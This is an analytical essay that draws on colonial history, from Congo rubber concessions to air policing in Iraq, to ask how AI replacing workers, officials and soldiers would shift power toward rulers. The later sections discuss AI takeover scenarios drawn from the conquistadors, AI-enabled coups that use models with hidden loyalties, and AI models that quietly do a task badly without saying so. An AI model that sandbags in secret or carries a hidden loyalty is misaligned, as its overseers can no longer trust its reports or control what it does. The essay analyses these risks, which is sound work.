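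Running away was therefore one of the few defences people had. *Hunting "Wrongdoers" and "Vagrants"* (Keese 2016) finds that temporary flight was an important protection against forced labour in the neighbouring French colony after the First World War. The rubber companies tried to stop people from leaving by keeping lists of villagers and holding chiefs responsible for those who left.

The companies also had little reason to think about the future. Plantations in Asia would soon compete with wild rubber, and its price fell steeply after 1910. By 1905 the companies had nearly exhausted the vines, and they left the following year. *The end of red rubber* (Harms, 1975) gives this exhaustion more weight than the European reform campaign that usually gets the credit. Employers may treat workers worse when they expect to need them for only a few more years. A company that plans to automate soon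 could likewise gain little from looking after its staff's health or skills.

Lowes and Montero also measured the long-term effects of the concessions, which had lasted only 14 years. The concession boundaries followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so villages just inside them should have been much like villages just outside. Lowes and Montero compared the two groups using household surveys from 2007 and 2014. People just inside the old concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, where the average was about five, and were about 26 percent less wealthy. Women and children there were also shorter for their age.

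Rubber was in demand on both sides of the concession boundary, but a company had a monopoly and the power to tax people in labour only on the inside. This suggests that these powers did the lasting damage, and that the need for labour did not prevent it. Villages outside the concessions were also under Leopold's rule, so the difference between the two sides probably understates the harm his regime did.

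### Needing workers without needing any one of them

Planters in the Caribbean needed enslaved workers so much that they bought them from another continent, and they still worked many of them to death. Traders landed roughly a million Africans in Jamaica, yet only about 310,000 enslaved people were living there when slavery ended. Some had gained their freedom and traders had sold others on to Spanish colonies, but the number was so low mainly because deaths exceeded births for most of the period. Disease, hunger and the work of growing and milling sugar contributed. In what became the United States, traders landed about 390,000 people, and the enslaved population grew to almost four million by 1860.

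The planters needed workers, but they could replace any one of them as long as slave ships kept arriving. Suppose that a slave costs £50 and that harsher work adds £4 a year to the value of the crop but raises the worker's yearly risk of death by 5 percentage points. The planter's expected loss from the added risk is 5 percent of £50, or £2.50 a year. This is less than the £4 gain, so the harsher work is profitable. If the price of a slave rises to £100, the expected loss rises to £5 a year, and the planter makes more money by keeping the work lighter.

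Something like this happened to a limited extent in the British colonies. Planters began to reward mothers for surviving children and to lighten the work of pregnant women as the campaign against the slave trade gained strength, and did so more after Britain banned the trade in 1807. Births came to exceed deaths in Barbados, but not in most of the other sugar islands before slavery ended. Sugar seems to have remained deadly even for free workers. Dippel and colleagues find that death rates after emancipation were higher in parishes with more land under cane, even when they compare parishes in the same colony and year.

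A high price gave enslaved people only limited protection, because it also meant that they went to whoever could pay it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a market in slaves makes them worse off, since the most productive employers buy them and also use the most force. The Congo companies had paid nothing for the villagers, so when a man died they lost only the rubber he would have gathered.

Rulers who needed labour had a reason to keep a population alive and in place. The rubber companies in the Congo forced people to stay in their villages, and planters in Jamaica did all they could to bring freed people back to the estates. Colonists in Australia needed little Aboriginal labour and drove people off the land. The need for labour gave people some protection, but it was weak, and Congolese villagers still died in enormous numbers.

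People whose labour was needed were much more likely to win rights if they could also withhold it. The Spanish needed forced labour at Potosí for more than two centuries and went on paying the men half an ordinary wage or less. In Jamaica, workers could move to land of their own, and across the sugar colonies they often organised strikes on individual plantations after 1838. In Saint-Domingue, enslaved people freed themselves by revolution. All of these actions were more damaging to planters because they needed the labour, so that need added to the workers' leverage. But where people could not leave, organise or revolt, the need for their labour mostly gave employers a reason to use force.

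### If rulers no longer need the work

If AI took away rulers' need for labour, people would lose a source of leverage, but rulers would also lose their main motive for forcing them to work. The second change would benefit anyone in the position of a Congolese rubber gatherer. In the starting case of the worked example, the worker ends up with −0.40. If a machine made his labour worthless, the employer would use no force and the worker would get his outside option of 0.1.

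But for most people today, the outside option is another job, and AI could take that too. Partial automation might even be worse for workers than full automation. If AI reduced the value of a successful job only from 1.3 to 1.2 but cut the outside option from 0.1 to zero, the gap between them would stay the same, so the employer would use as much force as before. The worker would end up with −0.50.

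Domar's account of how slavery might end without reform resembles full automation. As population grows and land becomes scarce, wages fall until a free worker costs little more than a slave. Owners then have no reason to keep slaves, who become "free provided they stay poor", and the landowners live on rent. A large supply of AI workers could have much the same effect as rapid population growth. In Domar's example, however, wages cannot stay below what a worker needs to survive, because employers still need living workers. If machines could do the work for less than a subsistence wage, this limit would disappear.

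When planters in the Virgin Islands stopped needing the freed people, the freed people did well because many planters abandoned their land. The owners of an automated economy would probably have uses for land and energy, so they would have less reason to leave.

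## Local intermediaries and the few officials above them

A government that wants people's labour or taxes has to know where they live, what they own and whether they have already paid. European officials in colonial Africa seldom knew any of this. Richens found about one administrator for every 30,000 people, so officials had little chance of learning it.

A district officer who met one five-person household each working day, 300 days a year, would need 20 years to meet everyone in a district of 30,000 people. The table repeats this calculation with Richens's more exact figures for particular colonies.

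| Colony, about 1937 | Africans per European administrator | Years to meet every household once |
|---|---|---|
| French Congo | 5,843 | 4 |
| Belgian Congo | 15,084 | 10 |
| Kenya | 18,697 | 12 |
| Gold Coast | 39,219 | 26 |
| Nigeria | 56,428 | 38 |
| Rwanda | 67,108 | 45 |
| Niger | 203,076 | 135 |
| All 33 colonies counted | 27,940 | 19 |

These figures leave out Europeans in the army, the police and technical departments such as railways and medicine. They also depend on who counts as an administrator. Many scholars have repeated a ratio of one administrator to 35,000 people for the Belgian Congo, but that omits 412 European "agents" who took censuses and ran public works. Richens includes them and gets one to about 15,000. Even in the French Congo, which had the most administrators relative to its population, each was responsible for nearly 6,000 people.

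Scholars traditionally described British rule as indirect and French rule as direct. Richens thinks the shortage of staff made the two much alike in practice. Both the highest and the lowest ratios in the table come from French colonies. As early as 1902, the French officer Hubert Lyautey wanted to leave policing, justice and tax collection to traditional chiefs as far as possible.

Such chiefs, like the clerks, interpreters and guards who worked with them, were intermediaries, meaning local people who carried out colonial rule. Colonial governments valued chiefs mostly because people already obeyed them. Donald Cameron, who governed Tanganyika, called Africans' loyalty to their own institutions one of "the most valuable possessions which we have inherited". Chiefs whom the government had appointed often lacked that loyalty. In southeastern Nigeria, where villages had made decisions collectively,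 such men had only the authority the government gave them, and critics mocked them as "warrant chiefs" for it.

### Robinson's theory of bargains

The British historian Ronald Robinson built a theory of empire on this dependence. In his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, he asked how a handful of Europeans had controlled the large societies of Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist elites had later persuaded them to leave. His answer to both was that empire rested on bargains with local elites. Colonial governments offered them benefits such as money, trade and support against rivals, and in return they kept order and supplied revenue and labour.

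In *Divide et Impera*, Xypolia explains that Robinson described two levels of bargaining. Local elites bargained with the Europeans, but they also had to accommodate the interests and customs of their own society. A chief could therefore promise the governor only what his people would tolerate. If he demanded more of them, they might stop obeying him, and he would be no use to the governor. In Robinson's account, colonial rule ended when the rulers ran out of people willing to make these bargains.

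Jack Gallagher, Robinson's long-time co-author, found that colonial governments could become more dependent on local allies by trying to do more. *Unfinished Decolonisation and Globalisation* (Hack, 2019) summarises his work on India, where the government needed more Indian allies because it wanted more revenue and more development. But the more it interfered in people's lives, the more reason Indians had to organise against it, and the more its allies could ask for. Reforms in 1919 and 1935 gave Indian politicians more power in the provinces, while Britain kept control of the central finances and the army. By 1939 Indians were replacing Britons in the civil service at a growing rate.

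Losing an intermediary could also lead to more direct rule instead of retreat, if the imperial power had the means and thought the territory was worth the cost. Hack describes how the Khedive, the ruler of Egypt, worked with Britain and France until the debts he had taken on to develop the country undermined his authority. Britain then occupied Egypt in 1882.

Robinson's theory is also hard to test, because a historian can explain an empire's survival by saying that its bargains held and its fall by saying that they failed. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues admit in *Cooperation and Empire* that the thesis may be something of a truism, although most earlier historians had ignored the people it describes. Better evidence comes from what intermediaries could do with an order they received.

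### From the governor to the household

In Nigeria in the late 1930s, chiefs and councils, which the British called "Native Authorities", collected a tax for the central government and kept a share. The governor set the general policy. He needed revenue because the British government expected colonies to cover their own running costs, but he could postpone a tax increase if he feared unrest. Governors sometimes also had private reasons to disregard their instructions. During the Napoleonic Wars, the governor of the French sugar island of Martinique ignored orders from Paris in exchange for rewards from the planters.

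The district officer had to turn the policy into a sum of money from particular villages. With more than 50,000 people in his care, he depended on the chief for the number of taxpayers. He could question a suspiciously low number, or accept it and keep his district quiet. He could also report a bad harvest and ask for more time. He had little reason to look closely, since a revolt would probably damage his career more than a revenue shortfall.

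The chief decided how much of the demand each household had to meet, which gave him the most opportunity to profit. He could report 800 taxpayers, collect from 1,000 and keep the difference. He could spare his relatives and overcharge his enemies. If the demand threatened his own position, he could collect it slowly and blame his people's poverty. Many chiefs also ran the local court, so a household might have to take a complaint about its tax to the man who had set it. According to Bührer and colleagues, German officials in Cameroon accused chiefs of using their courts to charge excessive fees.

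Clerks and interpreters could also profit, because an officer who did not speak the local language heard complaints only through them. Guards in British, French and Portuguese colonies were often poorly paid men working far from home, with no local connections and little support from their European superiors. Many resorted to extortion and violence to get the tax or labour they were ordered to collect.

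A household could hide some of its property, pay late, or move away. But the chief, the clerk and the guard could all make up their own losses by taking more from the household, which had nobody to pass its losses on to.

British officials also demanded labour through the chiefs. They would tell a chief that a road needed repair, and he would choose who had to work on it, which gave him another favour to sell. Nobody knows how much forced labour Native Authorities used, because the British government obscured the practice to appear to comply with the 1926 convention on slavery. In French Africa, where better records survive, forced labour was in some cases worth as much to the government as all its cash revenue. Tax figures alone can therefore greatly understate what people had to give.

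### When Africans controlled their own budgets

In 1948 district officers answered a questionnaire for Lord Hailey, who was writing a report on African local government. He asked how each Native Authority chose its chief, ran its courts and set its budget. The answers from Nigeria, the Gold Coast, Kenya and Nyasaland (now Malawi) cover just over half of the Africans then under British rule. Together with tax records, they suggest that the British raised more local revenue where they gave up more control.

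Native Authorities collected an average of 39 pence a head. Those that set their own budgets collected about 17 pence more than those whose budgets the district officer wholly or partly set, after allowing for cash crops, railways and the distance to a large city. Growing a cash crop such as cocoa was associated with only 10 or 11 pence more. Authorities also collected more where local custom rather than the government determined who became chief. Authorities with a chief and a council collected about 13 pence more than those with only a council. Some of these councils gave a voice to people outside the traditional elite, such as migrants and Africans educated in mission schools.

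This does not prove that local control caused the higher revenue. In 1937 the government of Nyasaland said it would hand over a service only when the Native Authority could afford to run it, so some authorities may have gained more control because they already had more money. Probably each increased the other. Either way, the British had a financial reason to share power with people who could raise revenue for them.

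The people who funded local authorities did not always get much in return. In 1947 the African council of North Kavirondo in Kenya spent about 30 percent of its budget on education and 9 percent on administration, mostly the salaries of chiefs and councillors. The Mlange authority in Nyasaland spent 47 percent on administration, and the district commissioner remarked that this did not "leave much" for anything else.

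### Coercion and the power of chiefs

Robinson called local elites who worked with the Europeans "collaborators". Bührer and colleagues point out that German and French readers associate the word with people who helped the Nazi occupation. In former colonies it suggests traitors to the nation, although many of these elites lived before their nations existed. Bührer and colleagues mostly prefer "cooperation", but admit that this word can make exploitation sound like a friendly partnership.

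The more serious objection is that people often bargained under threat. The South African writer Ruth First accepts that colonial powers found willing allies, but insists that these powers owed their presence to force. Officials also coerced local leaders into giving statements of consent, as Bührer and colleagues note, so these agreements may look more voluntary in the documents than they were. When cooperation failed, colonial governments usually tried to enforce it violently.

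This criticism changes how we should understand Robinson's bargains but does not refute him. A chief who agrees because soldiers might burn his town can still hide taxpayers afterwards. Some intermediaries also had a real choice. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served Indian rulers for generations, offered his services to the British in Bengal in the 1770s. He knew, and wrote, that the East India Company's misgovernment was draining the province of its wealth.

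Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan political scientist, focused more on the people below the chief. In *Citizen and Subject* (1996) he described indirect rule as "decentralized despotism". The chief could make rules, judge those who broke them, collect taxes and force people to work, and often the only person who could stop him was a distant European officer who needed his help. According to Richens, status and wealth in most African societies before colonial rule had depended on attracting followers. A leader who treated people badly therefore risked losing them to a rival. Colonial governments weakened this check by assigning people to tribes with fixed boundaries and by supporting the chief from outside.

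Mamdani's description fits some places much better than others. In two-thirds of the Native Authorities on the Gold Coast, people had removed a chief at some point. Hailey's questionnaires record no such removals in Kenya, where headmen had begun as government appointees. An unpopular chief therefore had good reason to worry about his people on the Gold Coast, but in Kenya he had more reason to worry about the district officer.

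### Leverage for chiefs or for their people

Suppose each household pays 10 shillings, of which the chief keeps 2 and the government gets 8. The government then becomes more dependent on the chief, and he demands 4. Either the government accepts 6 and households still pay 10, or it insists on 8 and they pay 12. Households benefit from the chief's leverage only if he uses it to reduce the total, perhaps by keeping 2 shillings and persuading the government to accept 5.

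Intermediaries often used their leverage for their own benefit. Richens explains that after conquering much of West Africa, the French tolerated slavery and even slave trading because they depended on the consent of African elites, whose bargaining power helped them keep other Africans enslaved. Davie (2000) finds in *Accounting for imperialism* that British officials in Fiji settled resistance to their accounting rules through bargaining that gave the high chiefs a "special immunity".

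Disputes over land had a similar result. British officials in the Gold Coast wanted to respect traditional land rights, but chiefs disagreed about what the tradition was. The chiefs' knowledge of custom gave them power over the officials, who could not easily prove them wrong. One official complained that the manufacture of new traditions had become "a rural industry". Chiefs spent heavily on lawsuits against one another, and Richens notes that farmers ultimately paid for them.

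Chiefs on the Gold Coast also used their power in ways that helped many of their people. In the 1930s they organised "hold-ups", in which farmers refused to sell their cocoa to European firms. Chiefs could make a hold-up much more effective because people obeyed them and the government needed them. They probably supported the farmers partly because they could lose their positions if they didn't, although some chiefs had cocoa interests of their own.

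Rulers could weaken both kinds of leverage by dividing people. Xypolia argues that Britain set communities against one another and separated elites from the rest of the population. An elite with government privileges would hesitate to join a revolt, and ordinary people might not trust it if it did. Officials could also turn to a rival elite. When the Nigerian city of Ibadan proved uncooperative, they tried to restore Oyo's old supremacy. The British needed an intermediary in the region, but not Ibadan's rulers in particular, much as a Caribbean planter needed workers but not any specific worker.

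### Replacing intermediaries with AI

AI could end the shortage of officials that made intermediaries necessary. A government with enough computing power could run a separate AI official for every household, each working from records of payments, property and movements. The chief's count of taxpayers would no longer matter much. His local knowledge would stop giving him leverage, and the government could replace him without finding someone equally well informed.

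Some of what chiefs knew would be harder to replace. They had a sense of how much their people would tolerate, and the government could learn from their reluctance to carry out an order. Bührer and colleagues regard replacing chiefs with a more bureaucratic colonial state as one of the main causes of decolonisation, because officials lost touch with their subjects. By reading people's messages, AI systems might detect anger sooner than a chief would, but people who know the government is monitoring them will learn to hide what they think.

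If the government replaced a chief with AI, it would also keep his cut. In the example above, it could collect the full 10 shillings, but households would pay the same unless it chose to charge less. Households would benefit more directly if AI replaced guards who extorted money or clerks who charged for passing on a complaint. Villagers in Cameroon who faced inflated court fees, for example, might have welcomed an honest AI system.

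The supplier of the AI could become a new and more powerful intermediary. At the end of the eighteenth century, the Nizam of Hyderabad in southern India wanted British troops to use against his Indian rivals. Bührer and colleagues describe how he came to depend on these troops, and how the British used this dependence to control his government. A president who buys an entire civil service from one AI company could end up in a similar position, particularly if nobody outside the company knows how to run the tax system.

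Intermediaries' discretion was often corrupt, but it also protected people from some of the demands made in the capital. Parsons (2016), in *The Unintended Consequences of Bureaucratic ‘Modernization’ in Post–World War II British Africa*, argues that inefficiency made empires more stable by forcing foreign rulers to moderate their demands for tribute and labour. After 1945 Britain's Labour government tried to make its African empire more efficient, which hastened the empire's end. An AI tax collector would never accept a false count out of pity or laziness. That would be good for taxpayers if the tax were fair and the alternative were a corrupt chief, but very bad for them if the tax were more than they could pay.

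Britain was demanding more from Africans while it still relied on them to administer the colonies and serve as soldiers, so people could resist the new demands by the same means as before. A government that had automated both its administration and its armed forces might be able to make harsher demands without giving anyone a new chance to resist. Parsons therefore does not show that efficiency is always dangerous for a dictator.

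Chiefs could also defect, either openly by joining the government's opponents or quietly by doing as little as possible. AI systems might not obey either, even though they have no relatives in the village to protect. A model with ethical doubts about a task might do it badly without saying so, which to a ruler would look much like a chief reporting 800 taxpayers when there are 1,000.

A ruler could try to retrain a disobedient model, which might be easier than finding a new chief whom people respected. But thousands of copies of the same model could disobey an order at once, whereas chiefs usually disobeyed at different times and for their own reasons. A government that had dismissed its human officials might have nobody to take over the work. This gives rulers a strong reason to keep some human staff, or to use models from several developers, even if a single AI system would be cheaper.

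Even if an AI administrator disobeyed the ruler, that would not give the population leverage. Farmers on the Gold Coast could influence a chief because he needed their support to keep his position, but people governed through an AI system could not threaten to withhold anything it needed. The system might still refuse to seize their food, but that would depend on how its developer had trained it and whether the ruler could change it.

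How much people would lose if AI replaced intermediaries therefore depends on whom those intermediaries answered to. Farmers on the Gold Coast would have lost chiefs whom they could remove and who sometimes took their side. Many Kenyans would have lost a government appointee, and the change would have mattered to them mainly if the AI collected more than he did. Today, people likewise have more to lose when AI takes over the work of an elected local council than when it takes over an office that already answers only to the president.

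## Soldiers, police and the technology of force

When chiefs and clerks could not get people to pay or work, colonial governments sent soldiers, most of whom were not European. Britain, for example, garrisoned much of East Africa with the King's African Rifles, in which African soldiers served under British officers. European troops cost more and fell ill more often in the tropics. Recruiting locally let a small country hold a large empire, but it also meant arming people who might turn on the government.

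### The Indian rebellion of 1857

In 1857 the East India Company had about 39,500 British troops in India and 311,000 Indian ones, including some 39,000 military police. Most of them belonged to three armies, named after the provinces of Bengal, Madras and Bombay. The armies' sizes in the table come from *East India Company armies on the eve of the Indian rebellion* (2013). The last column gives the limit that a royal commission recommended in 1859 for infantry and cavalry.

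| Army | British troops, 1857 | Indian troops, 1857 | Indians per British soldier, 1857 | Recommended limit, 1859 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 21,432 | 137,571 | 6.4 | 2 |
| Madras | 8,708 | 49,252 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Bombay | 9,360 | 44,928 | 4.8 | 3 |

The Bengal army recruited most of its infantry from high-caste Hindu families in Oudh, a kingdom on the Ganges plain, and the districts around it. In 1856 the Company annexed Oudh and began to require new recruits to serve overseas, although many high-caste Hindus believed a sea voyage would pollute them. Early the next year a rumour spread that the grease on some new rifle cartridges came from cows and pigs. Soldiers opened cartridges with their teeth, so the rumour horrified both Hindus and Muslims.

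On 9 May, at Meerut near Delhi, the army put 85 cavalrymen in irons for refusing the cartridges. Their comrades freed them the next day, killed British officers and civilians, and went to Delhi, where they persuaded the 81-year-old Mughal emperor to lead them. The revolt spread across northern India as other regiments mutinied and landlords, peasants and dispossessed princes joined.

*The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David 2001) argues that the soldiers who rebelled behaved more like discontented employees than like men defending their religion and caste, which most historians have thought was their main motive. An infantry private, or sepoy, earned 7 rupees a month, and the rebel government in Delhi offered 10. Promotion was by seniority, and relations with British officers had been worsening for years. Mutinous regiments kept their ranks, drill and even courts martial,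 which David takes as a sign that they hoped a new ruler would employ them. In August 1857, with the British camped outside Delhi, one regiment petitioned the emperor because latecomers had joined the same seniority list as men who had been fighting all summer.

That petition is hard to explain if only religion mattered. But the mutineers constantly appealed to religion, and an army that expects a war will keep its ranks and drill whatever its motives. The two explanations also overlap. The historian Eric Stokes suggested that sepoys feared losing caste because their caste gave them a near monopoly of army jobs. The Victorian historian John Kaye, whom David quotes, wrote that the sepoy had also grown more aware of "the extent to which we were dependent upon his fidelity".

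David counts about 66,000 men in the Bengal army's regular infantry, excluding those on leave. About 55 percent mutinied, 9 percent stayed loyal, and the British disarmed or disbanded the other 36 percent. Indian officers were about twice as likely as other ranks to stay loyal, probably because many of them would soon receive a pension.

The British won largely because other Indians fought for them. The Madras and Bombay armies, which recruited more widely, mostly obeyed orders. Nepal sent troops, and most of the large princely states stayed out of the revolt. In the Punjab, which the Company had annexed only eight years earlier, the British raised 34,000 new soldiers. An 1859 dispatch in The London Gazette puts the total there at 58,815, including police. Only about 3,000 of the 11,000 troops who besieged Delhi were British regulars. The rest were mainly Punjabis, Sikhs, Gurkhas and Kashmiris.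 The besiegers took the city in September from 12,000 sepoys and perhaps 30,000 irregular fighters.

The rebels also ran out of money. By early September their troops in Delhi were demanding 573,000 rupees a month, and their government could give each sepoy only one rupee. Meanwhile, Britain more than doubled the number of Europeans in its forces in India, to 98,000 by 1859. About 6,000 British people died in the rebellion. Perhaps 800,000 Indians died in the rebellion and the famines and epidemics that followed.

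The victory left the British dependent on a different group of soldiers. The chief commissioner of the Punjab wanted to keep the new recruits from "feeling that they were the right arm of the British power". The royal commission, under General Jonathan Peel, called for 80,000 European troops and put nearly all the artillery in European hands. Britain kept roughly these proportions for a long time. In 1930 a minister told parliament that there was one British soldier in India for every 2.4 Indian ones (Hansard, 1930).

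The army also shifted its recruiting from Oudh to the Punjab, Nepal and the north-west frontier, and by 1893 only nine of the Bengal army's 64 infantry regiments consisted of high-caste Hindus. Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, wanted neighbouring regiments to have so little in common that if one mutinied, the next would be "ready to fire into it". Some regiments mixed men of different castes and religions in every company, but their commanders reported that long service together was wearing the differences away. The government saw this as a danger and abolished mixed companies in 1883.

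The reforms raised pay for cavalrymen and Indian officers and made promotion depend more on merit. But sepoys still earned 7 rupees a month until 1895, although food had become much more expensive. The men who had rebelled lost their jobs or their lives. The British needed Indian soldiers as much after 1857 as before, and they responded to the mutiny mainly by making sure that no single group would be so hard to replace again.

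### Cortés and Pizarro

A few hundred Spaniards brought down empires of millions, which is surprising if the Company could not hold India without Indian soldiers. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) argues from such cases that an AI might take over the world with only a modest advantage over its opponents.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, when the Aztec capital alone had more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had captured several important Indian Ocean ports for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men.

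Steel, horses and guns helped Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque but did not give them an overwhelming advantage, and some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. An AI might likewise need to be only somewhat more cunning than its opponents to defeat them.

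Critics reply that disease and local allies explain much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were already suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted the point about disease and limited his claim to times of chaos, but he withdrew this concession after reading three long histories of the conquests. Albuquerque's success without the help of a plague supports Kokotajlo, although Albuquerque was holding ports, which is much easier than ruling a country.

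The point about allies is more damaging. In the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, making up roughly 1 percent of the army. A year earlier, with far fewer allies, the Spaniards had fled the same city after heavy losses. Kokotajlo agrees that allies were crucial and counts winning them over as part of the conquerors' skill. This is reasonable, but it makes Cortés an example of a few people gaining control of a large army rather than managing without one.

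Pizarro depended less on allies at the start. He took the Inca emperor hostage in a single ambush and gave orders through him for months, which worked because so many people were used to obeying one man. A country whose police and army were AI systems obeying one office would have a similar weakness, since whoever captured that office would control everything else.

The conquerors' allies soon lost most of their leverage. After the Aztecs fell, Spain broke its treaties and took control of the whole region, although the city of Tlaxcala kept some privileges. Kokotajlo imagines a similar outcome with AI, in which a human faction with AI advisers defeats its rivals and the advisers end up in charge. Such a faction may stop needing the people who helped it win.

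### Policing Iraq from the air

Britain came closer to replacing soldiers with machines in Iraq, which it took from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War. In 1920 much of the country revolted. Britain already had 60,200 troops there and sent over 29,000 more, most of them from the Indian army. Corum reports in *Air Control* that suppressing the revolt cost £40 million and left 1,040 soldiers dead or missing. An estimated 8,450 rebels died.

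Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force, offered to police Iraq for a fraction of the cost of a large garrison. He had a strong reason to promise a lot, because the army and navy wanted to take over his new service. The RAF had just helped defeat a rebel leader in Somaliland for only £80,000, although it flew most of its missions there in support of ground troops. In October 1922 it took command in Iraq with eight squadrons and four companies of armoured cars.

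Colonial armies had long punished rebellious tribes by marching to their villages, burning houses and destroying crops. The RAF did much the same with bombs. Its draft guidance claimed that four or five planes could practically wipe out a large village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people. Each plane carried two men, so ten airmen could do what had once taken a column of soldiers. In a passage that Global Policy Forum reproduces, Trenchard reasoned that tribesmen would give in if they had nobody to kill and no rifles to capture.

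After criticism in parliament, the RAF adopted a policy of warning villagers before it bombed their houses, but it did not always follow it. It also bombed tribes that refused to pay tax. The British high commissioner defended this by arguing that not paying was defiance of the government, and according to Corum, tax payments rose to a satisfactory level. For tax collection, at least, aircraft replaced some of the soldiers who would otherwise have had to visit the villages.

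Air policing was cheap for British taxpayers. The garrison had cost about £30 million a year soon after the war, but by the late 1920s Britain was spending only a few million. Part of the saving came from making India and Iraq pay. The government announced that it had withdrawn the British army from Iraq, without drawing attention to the Indian brigades that replaced it at India's expense. Britain also recruited and trained an Iraqi army, funded by Iraqi taxes. By 1926 it had six infantry battalions, four cavalry regiments and four artillery batteries.

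The British needed these ground forces. When the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud rebelled in 1923, the RAF bombed his capital for several months without noticeably weakening his support. Driving him into exile took three years and required columns of soldiers and police working with the aircraft. His men learned to move at night and hide their camps. When he returned in 1930, the British forbade bombing villages because it would probably win him more followers.

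Pilots also had to know whom to bomb. The RAF relied on intelligence officers who lived in the districts and collected information from local people. Even so, one village looked much like another from 7,000 feet, and aircraft sometimes attacked friendly tribes by mistake. The RAF dropped 182 bombs on India's north-west frontier in November 1928, and 102 of them missed the target villages. Once the bombing stopped, somebody still had to collect the tax, settle disputes and decide what counted as an offence. In Iraq, a new Arab monarchy mostly did this, with British advisers.

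Some people in the RAF objected to its methods. Air Commodore Lionel Charlton, a senior staff officer in Iraq, asked to leave his post after visiting a hospital where victims of the bombing were recovering. The RAF sent him home, and the bombing continued. An officer's refusal had little effect because the campaign needed few people and others were willing to take his place.

In Palestine, where a revolt began in 1936, the army rejected an RAF proposal to bomb every village that "speaks out of turn" and brought in thousands of troops instead. Corum thinks this saved air policing from an obvious failure, because Palestine was more urban and the outside world was watching.

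Aircraft in the 1920s could destroy a house but could not search it or arrest the right person inside. AI could remove much of this limitation by using cameras, phone records and ground robots to do the work of informants and police patrols. The history of Iraq therefore probably understates what AI forces could do. But it is a good reason to doubt early claims about a new weapon, especially from people who want to sell or command it.

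### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three main ways that sufficiently advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize power without human supporters. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law. The head of an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty that persists after governments and armies adopt them. A few executives or officials could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it in place of the strategists, weapons designers and other experts they would otherwise need. In each case, the plotters would not need to persuade people who might refuse or expose them. After the coup, they could use AI to replace striking workers and eventually their own allies.

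Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of ten commanders, and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is only 11 percent. If AI reduced the number of commanders needed to three, the chance would rise to 51 percent. Real commanders watch each other, so one refusal can encourage more, and an early success can win over doubters. But reducing the number of people a plot needs still leaves fewer who can stop it by refusing.

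The danger of an AI-enabled coup could begin when AI controlled only part of a country's armed forces. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, as long as other forces did not intervene. An AI-enabled coup would still require AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and governments willing to trust it with weapons.

It would also depend on whether the AI obeyed. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a ruler cannot unite all of a country's armed forces against its people. This resembles Wood's plan to keep Indian regiments unlike one another, though he wanted to stop soldiers from uniting against their rulers. The same division could serve either purpose, depending on who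 controlled the separate forces.

### Human refusal in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which could cancel the declaration by majority vote. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the command that defends the capital, testified that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove the members.

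Some soldiers broke windows and entered the building, but they moved slowly and did not fire on the crowd outside. Members climbed over fences to get in, and staff blocked corridors with furniture. About two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the speed of the vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

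Very few of these soldiers openly defied anyone, but commanders hesitated for a couple of hours, and that was enough to stop the coup. Some may have feared prosecution, since South Korean courts had convicted the generals behind an earlier coup. A robot would have no such fear. It might have reached the chamber in minutes, or it might have refused at once because its developer had trained it to respect the constitution. Whether AI would make such a coup easier therefore depends heavily on what its developers and buyers decide long before any crisis.

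### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI company can also refuse to let an army use its systems for certain purposes. Anthropic sold its Claude models for national security work, but its terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. In March he declared the use of Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

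A federal appeals court upheld the decision in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The British similarly worried that the sepoys could turn the army's own weapons against it. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A federal court in California had already found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

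People can reasonably disagree about whether a company should have this power. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and a country might not want its army to depend on a supplier's moral judgment. But Anthropic was refusing to supply AI for the two uses that would most reduce a government's dependence on soldiers and informants.

Anthropic's refusal probably protects the public less than the hesitation of South Korea's commanders did. Yoon had no time to find other troops, but the Pentagon has months to find another supplier. The British similarly replaced soldiers from Oudh with Punjabis. The refusal would have more effect if every leading AI company set the same limits, or if Congress wrote them into law.

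## Legitimacy among subjects and at home

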